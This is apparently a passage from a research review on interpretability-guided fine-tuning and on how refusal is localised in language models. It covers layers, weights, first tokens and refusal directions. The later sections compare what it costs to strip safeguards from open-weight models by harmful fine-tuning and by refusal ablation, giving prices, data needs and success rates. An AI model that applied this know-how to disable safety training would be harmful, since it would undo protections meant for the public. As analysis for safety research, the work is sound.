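Ha Xuan and colleagues compared the selectors by giving each the same number of trainable weights. In the main experiment, they used about 15 million weights and trained the model on 1,024 Swahili sentences to list each name with its type and position in a strict format. They trained three models per selector and tested each on 200 sentences. They also ran this task once with about 60 million weights and a looser prompt, and tried English-to-Swahili translation once with the larger number of weights.

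The table gives F1 scores for names and types, where a perfect score is 1, and BLEU scores for translation. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation.

| Selector | Names, small budget | Names, large budget | Translation | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 0.539 | 0.604 | 11.33 | 19 s |
| Causal | 0.511 | 0.583 | 11.17 | 1.7 h |
| Weight size | 0.496 | 0.614 | 11.28 | 11 s |
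| Random | 0.433 | 0.600 | 11.04 | – |
| Gradient | 0.338 | – | – | a short training pass |

In the main experiment, the causal selector beat random choice by 0.079, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.049 to 0.107. It trailed activation size by 0.028, and the interval for that difference also excluded zero. Its lead over weight size could be due to chance. With the larger budget, it scored below random choice, and in translation no difference between selectors was statistically reliable. It did not come first in any of the three comparisons, although it took by far the longest to compute. Training and testing a model took only 10 to 15 minutes.

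Ha Xuan and colleagues suggest this happens because the task combines two skills, finding the right names and writing in a rigid format. The components that produce brackets and labels are active on every prompt, so they rank high on activation size. Patching tends to miss them because the format stays the same when the name changes. Noise in the scores doesn't seem to be the reason, since repeating the patching with a different random seed gave almost the same MLPs and a moderately similar set of heads.

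This is plausible but weakly supported. On a separate measure of whether the model located the names, the causal selector scored 0.208 and activation size scored 0.202, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The results on this measure are also puzzling, because the paper defines it more leniently than the main score. It should never be lower than the main score, but it is lower for every selector.

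The experiment has other limits. Several heads share the matrices that the add-ons modify, so the researchers could not train only the heads they had chosen. They also did not check whether the tasks depend on a small set of components. If the tasks don't, identifying the important components is of little use. Still, this is the fairest test of premise 2 for ordinary fine-tuning, because it compared the causal selector with rules that practitioners could use instead.

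*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) contains a smaller test with a similar result. Its training system uses activations to pick 8 of the 36 layers in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. Training those layers gave 39.8 percent accuracy on a scheduling task, while training randomly chosen layers gave 40.7 percent. Training time was about the same.

### Favourable results and what they compare against

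*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* reports more success with Adaptive-LoRA. This method sets each layer's attention and MLP outputs to zero, one at a time, and measures how much this changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. A layer's score is the sum of its two effects, averaged over example prompts. With 30 prompts, scoring took between 20 and 62 seconds.

The main experiment used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and 28 layers. Adaptive-LoRA trained 8 of the layers, which cut the number of trainable weights by about 70 percent. At rank 16, it averaged 59.1 percent on eight commonsense tests and 43.3 percent on three maths tests. LoRA in all 28 layers averaged 56.9 and 41.1 percent. Two LoRA variants that trained every layer also did worse than Adaptive-LoRA.

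All the competing methods in this test trained every layer, so the test can't separate the benefit of choosing the right layers from the benefit of training fewer. Training fewer layers might itself help, for instance by making it harder for a model to memorize its training data. The gain was also smaller in larger models, averaging about 0.2 percentage points over three runs each for models with 8 billion and 32 billion weights.

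Elsewhere, the paper compares Adaptive-LoRA with simple layer choices, mostly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With 12 of 36 layers trained, perplexity was 12.32 for the layers Adaptive-LoRA chose, 16.42 for random layers, 14.06 for the first 12 and 15.00 for the last 12. This clear advantage depended on the number of layers trained. Training the first layers worked almost as well with 4 or 24 layers, and better with 28 or 32. Training all 36 gave a perplexity of 5.75, so using fewer layers hurt performance here, unlike in the accuracy tests.

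In one accuracy comparison on a model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning the chosen layers gave 75.2 percent and fine-tuning random layers gave 70.2 percent. Layers chosen with prompts from a different kind of task still gave 72.8 to 73.5 percent, so some of the advantage seems to come from layers that are useful for many tasks. The score used to choose layers is consistent with this. It is causal because it comes from an intervention, but it measures how much a layer matters to the model's next prediction, not what the layer does.

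In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) chose which layers to train with the aim of preserving a model's existing abilities. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the running state before the layer and after it. The similarity is 1 if the layer leaves the state's direction unchanged, and lower the more the layer turns it. They trained only the layers that scored below 0.85. Computing the scores for a model with 3 billion weights took 2.8 seconds and did not require patching, ablation or an explanation of what any layer does.

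Unlike the main test of Adaptive-LoRA, theirs included a baseline that trained the same number of layers chosen at random. They trained four models on maths problems and then gave them commonsense tests, with these average scores:

| Model | Before training | All layers | Random layers | Chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
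| Llama-3-8B | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 |

Training the chosen layers gave the best result of any trained model in every row, and beat training random layers on maths by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The choice mattered less on Llama-3.2-3B, where random layers achieved about 90 percent of the chosen layers' improvement over training every layer, than on Mistral-7B, where they achieved only about 16 percent.

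The commonsense scores may depend on more than retained knowledge. Llama-3-8B scored 32.0 percent before training, little better than guessing on these multiple-choice tests, and 61.7 percent after ordinary LoRA training on code. The training probably changed how the model responds to test questions, since programming exercises are unlikely to have taught it that much common sense.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, propose a reusable profile of a model called a Layer Card. It records each layer's training cost and performance, along with an estimate of how much training that layer could reduce the error:

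signal = average gradient size / √(average squared activation size)

Layers with large activations also tend to have large gradients, and dividing by activation size corrects for this. Computing the whole profile for a GPT-2 model took 1.35 seconds.

On GPT-2 Medium, in a task that turns structured data into sentences, the best placement scored 2.856 on a measure of agreement with human-written text. Four evenly spaced layers scored 2.752, four random layers scored 2.574, and the four layers with the weakest signal, the worst placement they tried, scored 1.354. The best placement was thus 4 percent better than even spacing and 11 percent better than random layers. Their headline result, a 111 percent improvement, is relative to the worst placement. On GPT-2 Large, the same placement beat random layers by only 1 percent.

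The layers with the strongest signal were also a poor choice, doing worse than random layers in five of six comparisons across two GPT-2 models and three datasets. Layers with a middling signal did best in four of the comparisons, and evenly spaced layers did best in the other two. Xu and colleagues explain that the layers with the strongest signal are early ones whose activations vary along only a few directions, which makes them hard to train even though they have the most to correct.

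The depth of the trained layers also affects how much time and memory training takes, because training works backwards from the model's output and can stop at the earliest layer that has an add-on. On GPT-2 Medium, training the weak-signal layers near the output took 30 to 34 percent less time and 56 percent less memory than training the strong-signal layers near the input. An engineer can save these resources without interpretability, but doing so usually lowers performance. On Qwen3-8B, training five layers near the output was 55 to 75 percent faster than training every layer, but scores fell by 10 to 17 percent.

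On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, no choice of five layers worked well for harder maths. The model scored 39.3 percent on one set of word problems when every layer was trained, and 10.7 percent with the best five-layer placement. If a task needs changes throughout the model, choosing a few layers more carefully can't make up for not training the rest.

### When locating first pays for itself

A more expensive selector can be worth its price if many training runs reuse the result. Let S be the cost of scoring the components once, n the number of runs that reuse the scores, and g the average saving per run compared with a default choice. Scoring pays when

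n × g > S

In the experiments by Ha Xuan and colleagues, S is about 100 minutes and a run takes about 12.5 minutes, the middle of their range. Suppose, for illustration, that a better choice of components let an engineer reach the same quality in a fifth less time, a saving the study didn't measure. Each run would be 2.5 minutes shorter, so it would take 40 runs to save as much time as the scoring took. If the better choice halved the length of a run, 16 runs would be enough. Scoring by activation size takes 19 seconds, so under either assumption the first run would save more time than the scoring took.

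The engineer could also spend the 100 minutes training and testing eight different placements, and keep the best. This measures how well each placement works, while patching only predicts it. On the Swahili task, activation size gave better results than patching in a fraction of the time, so patching would not have been worthwhile for any number of runs.

Scoring is easier to justify for longer training runs. If training took 100 hours and scoring still took 1.7, cutting training time by 1.7 percent on a single run would make up for the scoring time, and trying eight placements would be impractical. A causal map would still have to be better than one that takes little compute, but even a slight improvement could make it worthwhile.

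The number of runs also depends on how well the scores carry over to other tasks and models. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, the sets of important layers for two datasets shared 39.5 percent of their combined members on average. Xu and colleagues found similar layer rankings across four tasks on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama-2 the ranking for one of the four tasks differed sharply from the rest. Someone who uses another researcher's published scores needs no scoring runs, provided the scores fit their own model and task.

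### Guiding what the model learns

Researchers can also use interpretability to constrain training without choosing which layers to train. Much of this work addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers deliberately train on such examples to test whether they can keep the harmful behavior from spreading to other topics.

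Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, researchers label directions in the model's activations as unwanted concepts, and the method removes those directions during training so that the model can't use the concepts to fit the training examples. Researchers have to identify the concepts beforehand, and the model also loses any legitimate use of them while training.

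Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this kind of intervention on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf told the model that a speaker was either reckless or cautious, had it read identical answers in both cases, and used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions. After ordinary training on bad advice, 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions only reduced it to 27.5 percent.

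The location mattered a great deal here, but it was a set of directions in the running state rather than a layer or a group of weights. Nadaf also tried to prevent the weight updates from writing along the same directions. This had almost no effect, as 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without the constraint. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they fit Hase and colleagues' point that a correct map of activations doesn't necessarily show which weights to change. Three attempts to edit the trait out of the weights after training also failed.

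Removing the directions stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of the drop is automatic, because the task score and the misalignment score come from the same rating, so anything that makes all the answers better behaved lowers the task score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can remove a trait and leave a closely related skill intact.

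Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept most of the narrow skill. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. From these they selected features that passed two tests: pushing the feature one way made a normal model more misaligned, and pushing it the opposite way made a misaligned model less so. During training, they then added a penalty:

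total error = task error + λ × sum of (movement of each feature in the unwanted direction)²

The movement is measured from the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose strengthening a feature promotes misalignment. If training raises the feature from 0.5 to 0.8, it adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum. If training lowers it to 0.3, it adds nothing. The model can still use the feature as much as before, which it could not do if the direction were missing.

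Across six subjects, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93 percent. Performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent, and the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. But misalignment came back when training continued for much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that the model had started to use other features or layers for the same purpose.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start from a written description of the trait and compare the model's average activations with and without the trait. They can then add the vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose that fitting some flattering examples requires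 a shift of two units towards sycophancy. If the added vector already supplies that shift, training doesn't need to build it into the weights, and the shift disappears when the vector is removed.

Subtracting the vector for a misaligned persona during training can increase misalignment. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which this raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction by pushing the weights further towards the persona.

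Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the additive method on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning the models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (made-up facts) brought their scores for that trait to between 89 and 100 percent. At the strongest setting, adding the vector during this training lowered the sycophancy scores to 27.9, 59.8 or 76.4 percent, depending on the model, but the hallucination scores only to between 70.0 and 94.6 percent. General knowledge hardly changed.

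Steering during training also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, although refusal wasn't the target. After fine-tuning on made-up facts, the models answered 61 to 91 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test. Adding the hallucination vector during training reduced this to between 4 and 22 percent. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects, and on a Llama model the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the large ones suggest that the hallucination vector overlaps with whatever governs refusal. A developer who steers one trait can therefore strengthen or weaken a safeguard without noticing, because a test of general knowledge doesn't measure refusal.

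For ordinary fine-tuning, premise 2 holds only weakly as a claim about layers. A bad choice of layers can waste most of a small budget, but spacing them evenly or choosing them with a statistic that takes seconds to compute usually avoids this, and causal localization has yet to do better than such rules. The evidence for internal directions is stronger, because in Nadaf's experiment they prevented a trait that random directions did not affect. Refusing harmful requests is also a general disposition, more like these traits than like extracting Swahili names, so the results on directions are probably a better guide than the results on layers to how much a finding about refusal could help with fine-tuning.

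## How concentrated safeguards are inside a model

Premise 1 is that safeguards sit in a limited part of a model and that researchers can find that part. Researchers have made this claim about layers, single weights, the first words of an answer, and directions in the running state. Their results are hard to compare, partly because their tests differ and partly because refusing a dangerous request involves more than one ability.

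### Recognizing harm, deciding to refuse and knowing the answer

A model may be able to detect that a request for poison instructions is harmful, to refuse it, and to answer it correctly. It can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that has only been pretrained could detect the harm and still give correct instructions.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) offers evidence that recognition and refusal are separate. Simple classifiers trained on models' internal states could pick out malicious requests in the early layers. In the middle layers, safety-trained models leaned towards words with a positive or negative tone, depending on the request. Models without safety training leaned towards the same neutral words, such as "answer", whatever the request was.

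Recognition of harmful content also continues after the model starts to answer. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the model's internal states indicate harm more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, even while the model keeps writing it. Partway through the answer, the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn. The signal was strong at these markers and much weaker at the answer's own words.

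*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2026) starts from the observation that a model able to fulfil a malicious request must already know how. Li and Kim argue that safety training teaches the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and gives it a few stock ways to refuse. Their view is close to Guo and colleagues' routing account.

### A band of middle layers

The claim about layers comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which describes a short run of consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. The evidence has two parts, and Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* on four small models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3 families.

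In the first part, the researchers ran 100 ordinary and 100 harmful questions through each model and recorded its internal state at the last token after every layer. They then measured the angle between the states for pairs of ordinary questions and for mixed pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. In the first few layers, the average angle was about the same for both kinds of pair. In the middle layers it became larger for the mixed pairs, and towards the end the difference between the two averages levelled off. Li and colleagues saw nearly the same pattern with nine other sets of harmful questions, and *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the pattern in every safety-trained model it examined.

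This part of the finding is solid, but like a probe result, it is only evidence about recognition. It shows at what depth harmful requests start to look different, but it doesn't show that those layers produce the refusal. The same limit applies to *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which trains a probe on each layer and calls the layers with the lowest error "safety-critical".

The second part is meant to locate the edges of the band by scaling the weights in a range of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. This part does test the effect of changing weights, but its results did not replicate. On Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the counts had several peaks, and the upper edge of the band could lie anywhere within a span of 13 layers. On Phi-3, two of the three sets of questions gave no edge. Li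 and colleagues had to build their own test for refusals because the original code was not available, but their results also varied between sets of questions when the test stayed the same.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took two models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without, and copied some of the first model's weights into the second to measure how much of the refusal behavior transferred. In their largest test, each model had 28 layers and about 7 billion weights. The researchers used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, and 100 harmless requests to check whether unnecessary refusals transferred too.

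| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Everything in the first half | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs, best block of four layers | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights account for more of the refusals than the attention weights do (61 versus 8). Even if those two groups don't overlap, they total only 69, so at least 31 of the refusals needed more than either kind of weight alone.

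Depth matters less than the paper's emphasis on a middle block suggests. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into seven blocks of four layers, which together restored 61 refusals, or about 9 each if they contributed equally. The best block, in the middle of the model, restored 13, and the next best restored 11. The middle block also came first in all six searches for the best combination, but in two it only tied with others on refusals. In a second pair of models, based on Llama, no single block restored more than 2 refusals out of 30. The blocks also interfere with each other, since the best six restored 64 refusals, three more than all seven.

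A transplant shows which weights add refusal to a model that lacks it. Removing refusal from a model that has it may require changing different weights, just as layer D in the made-up model was the best place to add an answer it had never stored.

### Single weights and neurons

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used ablation to find weights that refusal depends on in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The weights that mattered most for refusal also mattered for other tasks. Without them, the smaller model's average score on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

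A much more selective group, less than 3 percent of the weights, mattered for refusing but little for ordinary tasks. Without it, the model refused almost no harmful requests, while its average score on ordinary tasks stayed above 0.5. In a related analysis of independent components of each weight matrix, rather than single weights, the figure was about 2.5 percent.

Three percent of a model with 7 billion weights is still about 210 million weights, roughly fifty times as many as in a rank-16 LoRA add-on that adapts one matrix in each of 32 layers. Wei and colleagues also measured refusal crudely, counting any answer without a typical refusal phrase, even a garbled one, as a failure to refuse.

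In the same study, Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of the smaller model's 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95 percent accuracy. Removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less, for a given loss of general ability, than removing weights chosen for their effect. Because probes can detect harmful requests in much of the model, detecting them in a particular head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head.

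Li and Kim repeated the search with whole neurons and channels, and sorted them by what the model lost when they were removed. In a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, 1.3 percent of these units served only refusal, 13 percent served only general ability, 15 percent served neither, and about 71 percent served both. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, 1.4 percent served only refusal.

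Removing the refusal-only units raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 29 to 93 percent, and Llama 2's share from 18 to 84 percent. Those tests left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. With the system prompt, Llama 2's share rose only from 3 to 19 percent. Removing the units classified as serving only general ability raised it to 23 percent. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the general-ability group is ten times larger and removing it badly damaged the model, but they do show that the sorting is imperfect and that general damage can weaken refusal. Li and Kim write that safety relies on the refusal-only units but is "not constructed by" them.

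If these small groups are a fixed part of the model, different sets of harmful questions should lead researchers to the same ones. Li and colleagues tested this with ten sets of questions. They used two scoring methods from Wei and colleagues, and a method for finding "safety neurons" from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. They measured agreement as

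overlap = number of components in all ten regions / number of components in at least one region

A score of 1 means all ten regions are identical. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 for single weights and from 0.48 to 0.62 for neurons. After the researchers excluded components that also mattered for ordinary questions, the scores fell to 0.15–0.37 for weights and 0.14–0.19 for neurons. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region.

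However, this measure can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. If ten regions of 100 weights each share the same 80 weights, and the other 20 in each region appear in no other, the overlap is 80 / (80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29. Ten small regions chosen at random would have almost no overlap. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a substantial common core, though it doesn't prove that there is one.

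The differences between question sources are harder to explain away. Nine of their ten question sets came from one source and the tenth from another. For neurons in Llama 3, excluding those that also served ordinary questions, the overlap fell by only 3.3 percent when the last set added came from the common source, but by 23.7 percent when it came from the other source. With the methods from Wei and colleagues, sets about similar kinds of harm also led to more similar regions. Someone who locates refusal using questions about cybercrime may thus find a somewhat different region from someone who uses questions about drugs.

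### The first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) located refusal in a model's output instead of its network. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B before and after safety training. Given 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1 percent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the safety-trained Gemma model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable".

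The researchers then gave both versions of each model the same harmful answers, one token at a time, and compared their predictions of the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities that the two versions give to each token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the trained version gives them 95 and 5 percent and the untrained version gives them 5 and 95 percent, the divergence is 2.65. If the figures are 60 and 40 percent against 50 and 50, it is only 0.02. Qi and colleagues found a high divergence over the first few tokens and a much lower one afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models predicted its continuation much as the untrained ones did.

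They also tested models without safety training by starting their answers with a refusal. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on which of five refusal phrases began the answer. Gemma's fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. The models had apparently learned from pretraining text that people who begin with an apology and a refusal seldom go on to give the instructions. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect just by making such openings likely.

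Qi and colleagues explain why training would produce this. People who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then refuse partway through. In later training, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at stopping a harmful answer it has already begun.

This is a claim about when refusal happens, and it doesn't exactly fit any of the four meanings of "where". Every layer and weight helps produce the first token, so knowing that the decision comes early in the answer doesn't show which weights to change. Still, it helps explain why refusal is fragile, since only a few predictions have to change for a refusal to disappear.

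How shallow safety training is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard form of preference training with one that presents the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, averaged over three models.

### One direction in the running state

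Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for premise 1 in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, and identified a single refusal direction in each. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model said it could not list three health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

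Both tests are causal, since adding the direction is similar to activation patching and suppressing it is an ablation. The finding covers more models and a wider range of sizes than the studies of layers and weights. Refusal ablation, the main example of informed removal, is a change that stops a model from representing the direction at all.

A single direction is a very small part of a running state, which can have thousands of dimensions. But many layers can contribute to that direction or respond to it. Refusal can therefore be concentrated in the state while the weights behind it are spread out, as the transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest they are.

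### Several components, one control

Later work disputes that refusal is only one direction. As Zong and colleagues summarize it, a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal occupies a cone with several dimensions. A cone of this kind contains every direction of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with no a below zero

where the v's are a few basic directions and the a's say how much of each to include. Many different directions inside the cone can control refusal. On this account, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found in each model is a real control but not the only one.

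In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether different kinds of refusal use different directions. They distinguished 11 kinds, including refusals to help with crimes, give professional advice, do things the model cannot do, and answer questions too incomplete to make sense of. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, they found a separate direction for each kind. The similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

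They then added each direction in turn while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Nearly every direction raised refusals in both groups, in most cases to above 90 percent. The wording of the refusals depended on the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while directions from safety refusals made it talk about harm or the law.

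At full strength, this similarity is partly automatic, because a model that refuses everything gets the same score whatever made it refuse. Joad and colleagues report the same joint rise at weaker settings, which is better evidence. In the Qwen model, however, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either refusal rate.

A small calculation shows how different directions can act as one control. Suppose that the direction for each kind of refusal has a shared part, s, and a part of its own, t:

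r₁ = s + t₁ and r₂ = s + t₂

Suppose s, t₁ and t₂ each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Then r₁ and r₂ each have length √2, and their similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues measured. If the later layers use only s to determine whether the model refuses, adding r₁ would push the model towards refusal exactly as much as adding r₂, and t₁ and t₂ would affect only how it phrases the refusal.

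Joad and colleagues found such a structure when they used sparse autoencoders to break the states into features. A small core of features was active in all 11 kinds of refusal, and a long tail of others was specific to particular styles or subjects. Steering the model with a handful of refusal features had much the same effect as adding a whole direction, while steering with random features had far less effect.

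Joad and colleagues got less consistent results from suppressing directions. Suppressing the direction for safety refusals ended most refusals of that kind, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that called for other kinds of refusal. On a mixed pool of refused requests, suppressing any one of the 11 directions usually stopped fewer than half of the refusals, but suppressing a component common to all of them stopped between 70 and 87 percent, depending on the model. Suppressing the main safety direction stopped at most 14 percent of refusals in that pool, which is hard to reconcile with the first result. Joad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues that found dormant refusal features, which become active only when researchers suppress earlier ones. A model may therefore have backup refusal features that a test of one direction misses.

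These revisions change the account of how refusal works more than the answer to premise 1. Refusal of dangerous requests has several components, but they seem to feed into a decision that depends on a few dimensions of the running state, which researchers can find. The premise is much weaker for layers and weights, because the best middle block restored only 13 refusals out of 100 and the supposed safety weights vary with the questions used to find them. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 72 billion weights. Joad and colleagues caution that models with 70 billion or more may have more redundant mechanisms, although Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in three models of that size.

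The decision to refuse is concentrated in a few dimensions of a model. Recognition of harm can be read from many parts of it, and a model that no longer refuses may still represent a request as dangerous. These studies also give no evidence that dangerous knowledge sits in the same few dimensions. If developers had kept a subject out of the model's training, someone who suppressed the decision to refuse would learn little about that subject from the model.

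## The cost of removing safeguards, with and without knowledge of the internals

Researchers can find the few dimensions of a model's activations that control refusal, so they can use knowledge of the internals to remove safeguards. Premise 3 is that this costs less than removal without that knowledge, and premise 4 is that the saving is large enough to matter. The best-known cost figures are under $200 for ordinary fine-tuning and under $5 for refusal ablation. These figures don't establish premise 3, because they come from different models and cover different expenses.

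### What counts as a cost

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can cost a person five things:

- compute, usually the rental of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run language models;
- data, meaning the example requests and answers they have to write, generate or find;
- skill, or how much they need to know before they can do it;
- time between downloading the model and having a working version that doesn't refuse;
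- capability, meaning whatever the model does worse afterwards.

The saving due to interpretability is then

saving = cost of the best uninformed removal − cost of informed removal

for the same model and the same result, such as an equal fall in refusals on the same set of requests. The uninformed removal has to be the best one available. If researchers compare informed removal with a wasteful fine-tuning run, an attacker could have made part of the saving they find just by fine-tuning more efficiently.

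The five costs have no common unit, so the saving has to be given separately for each, and some of the savings can be negative. Suppose, using made-up figures, that fine-tuning costs $3, needs 50 example answers and lowers the quality of the model's answers by 10 points, while refusal ablation costs $4, needs no example answers and lowers quality by 1 point. Ablation then saves 50 example answers and 9 points of quality but costs $1 more. Most people would gladly pay the extra dollar, even though fine-tuning is cheaper.

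This definition leaves out the cost of discovering the refusal direction, because researchers have already paid it.

### The price of ordinary fine-tuning

The first widely cited prices date from October 2023, when *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nearly any harmful request. This isn't a price for open-weight models, because OpenAI ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own servers and sold fine-tuning as a service, but the result does show how little data removing safeguards can take.

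In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned models with public weights to remove their safeguards. Their budget of under $200 covered renting one GPU and generating the training examples. On a test they wrote, the original model with 70 billion weights refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned version refused 5. Its scores on two exams of general ability rose slightly, from 0.62 to 0.63 and from 0.82 to 0.83. They published neither the modified weights nor the training examples.

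Removing safeguards had become much cheaper by mid-2024. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reported that ordinary fine-tuning could do it in five minutes for under $0.50 on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, and in 45 minutes for under $2.50 on one with 70 billion. Volkov credits better algorithms, and estimates that the job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The modified models scored close to the originals on standard exams. The prices exclude the training examples, which came from earlier projects. Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025.

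At these prices, removing the safeguards costs much less than running the model for a day. The fine-tuning cost $2.50 for 45 minutes, or $3.33 an hour, so a full day on the same GPU would cost about $80, 32 times as much.

Removing safeguards takes little data for open-weight models too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, notes that fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse even techniques intended to make models resist harmful fine-tuning, though this still requires someone who can fine-tune a model.

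### The price of refusal ablation

Arditi and colleagues estimate that refusal ablation costs less than $5 in compute for a model with 70 billion weights. It requires no training and no examples of harmful answers, although it does require harmful requests.

The edited models kept nearly all of their measured ability. After the edit, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 79.8 on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, down from 79.9, and 90.8 on school maths problems, down from 91.2. Only two of the 13 models had a score that changed by more than chance could explain.

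The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The largest model in each of the five families lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on it. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers subjects such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. Earlier researchers had seen the same drop after removing safeguards by fine-tuning, so the drop isn't clear evidence for either method.

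The removal was also incomplete for some models. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights gave harmful answers to 62.9 percent of a standard set of 159 harmful requests. With its usual system prompt, the figure was 4.4 percent. An edited Qwen model of similar size gave harmful answers to about 79 percent either way. People who run a model themselves control the system prompt, so the figures without it are more relevant here.

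*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compares five pairs of older and newer models and finds that refusal ablation, popularly called "abliteration", has not become consistently harder on the newer ones.

### Why $200 and $5 do not give the saving

Interpretability does not account for all of the 40-fold difference between the $200 budget and the $5 estimate. The $200 budget included the creation of training data, while the $5 estimate covers only compute. The budget also dates from 2023, before fine-tuning became much cheaper for reasons unrelated to interpretability.

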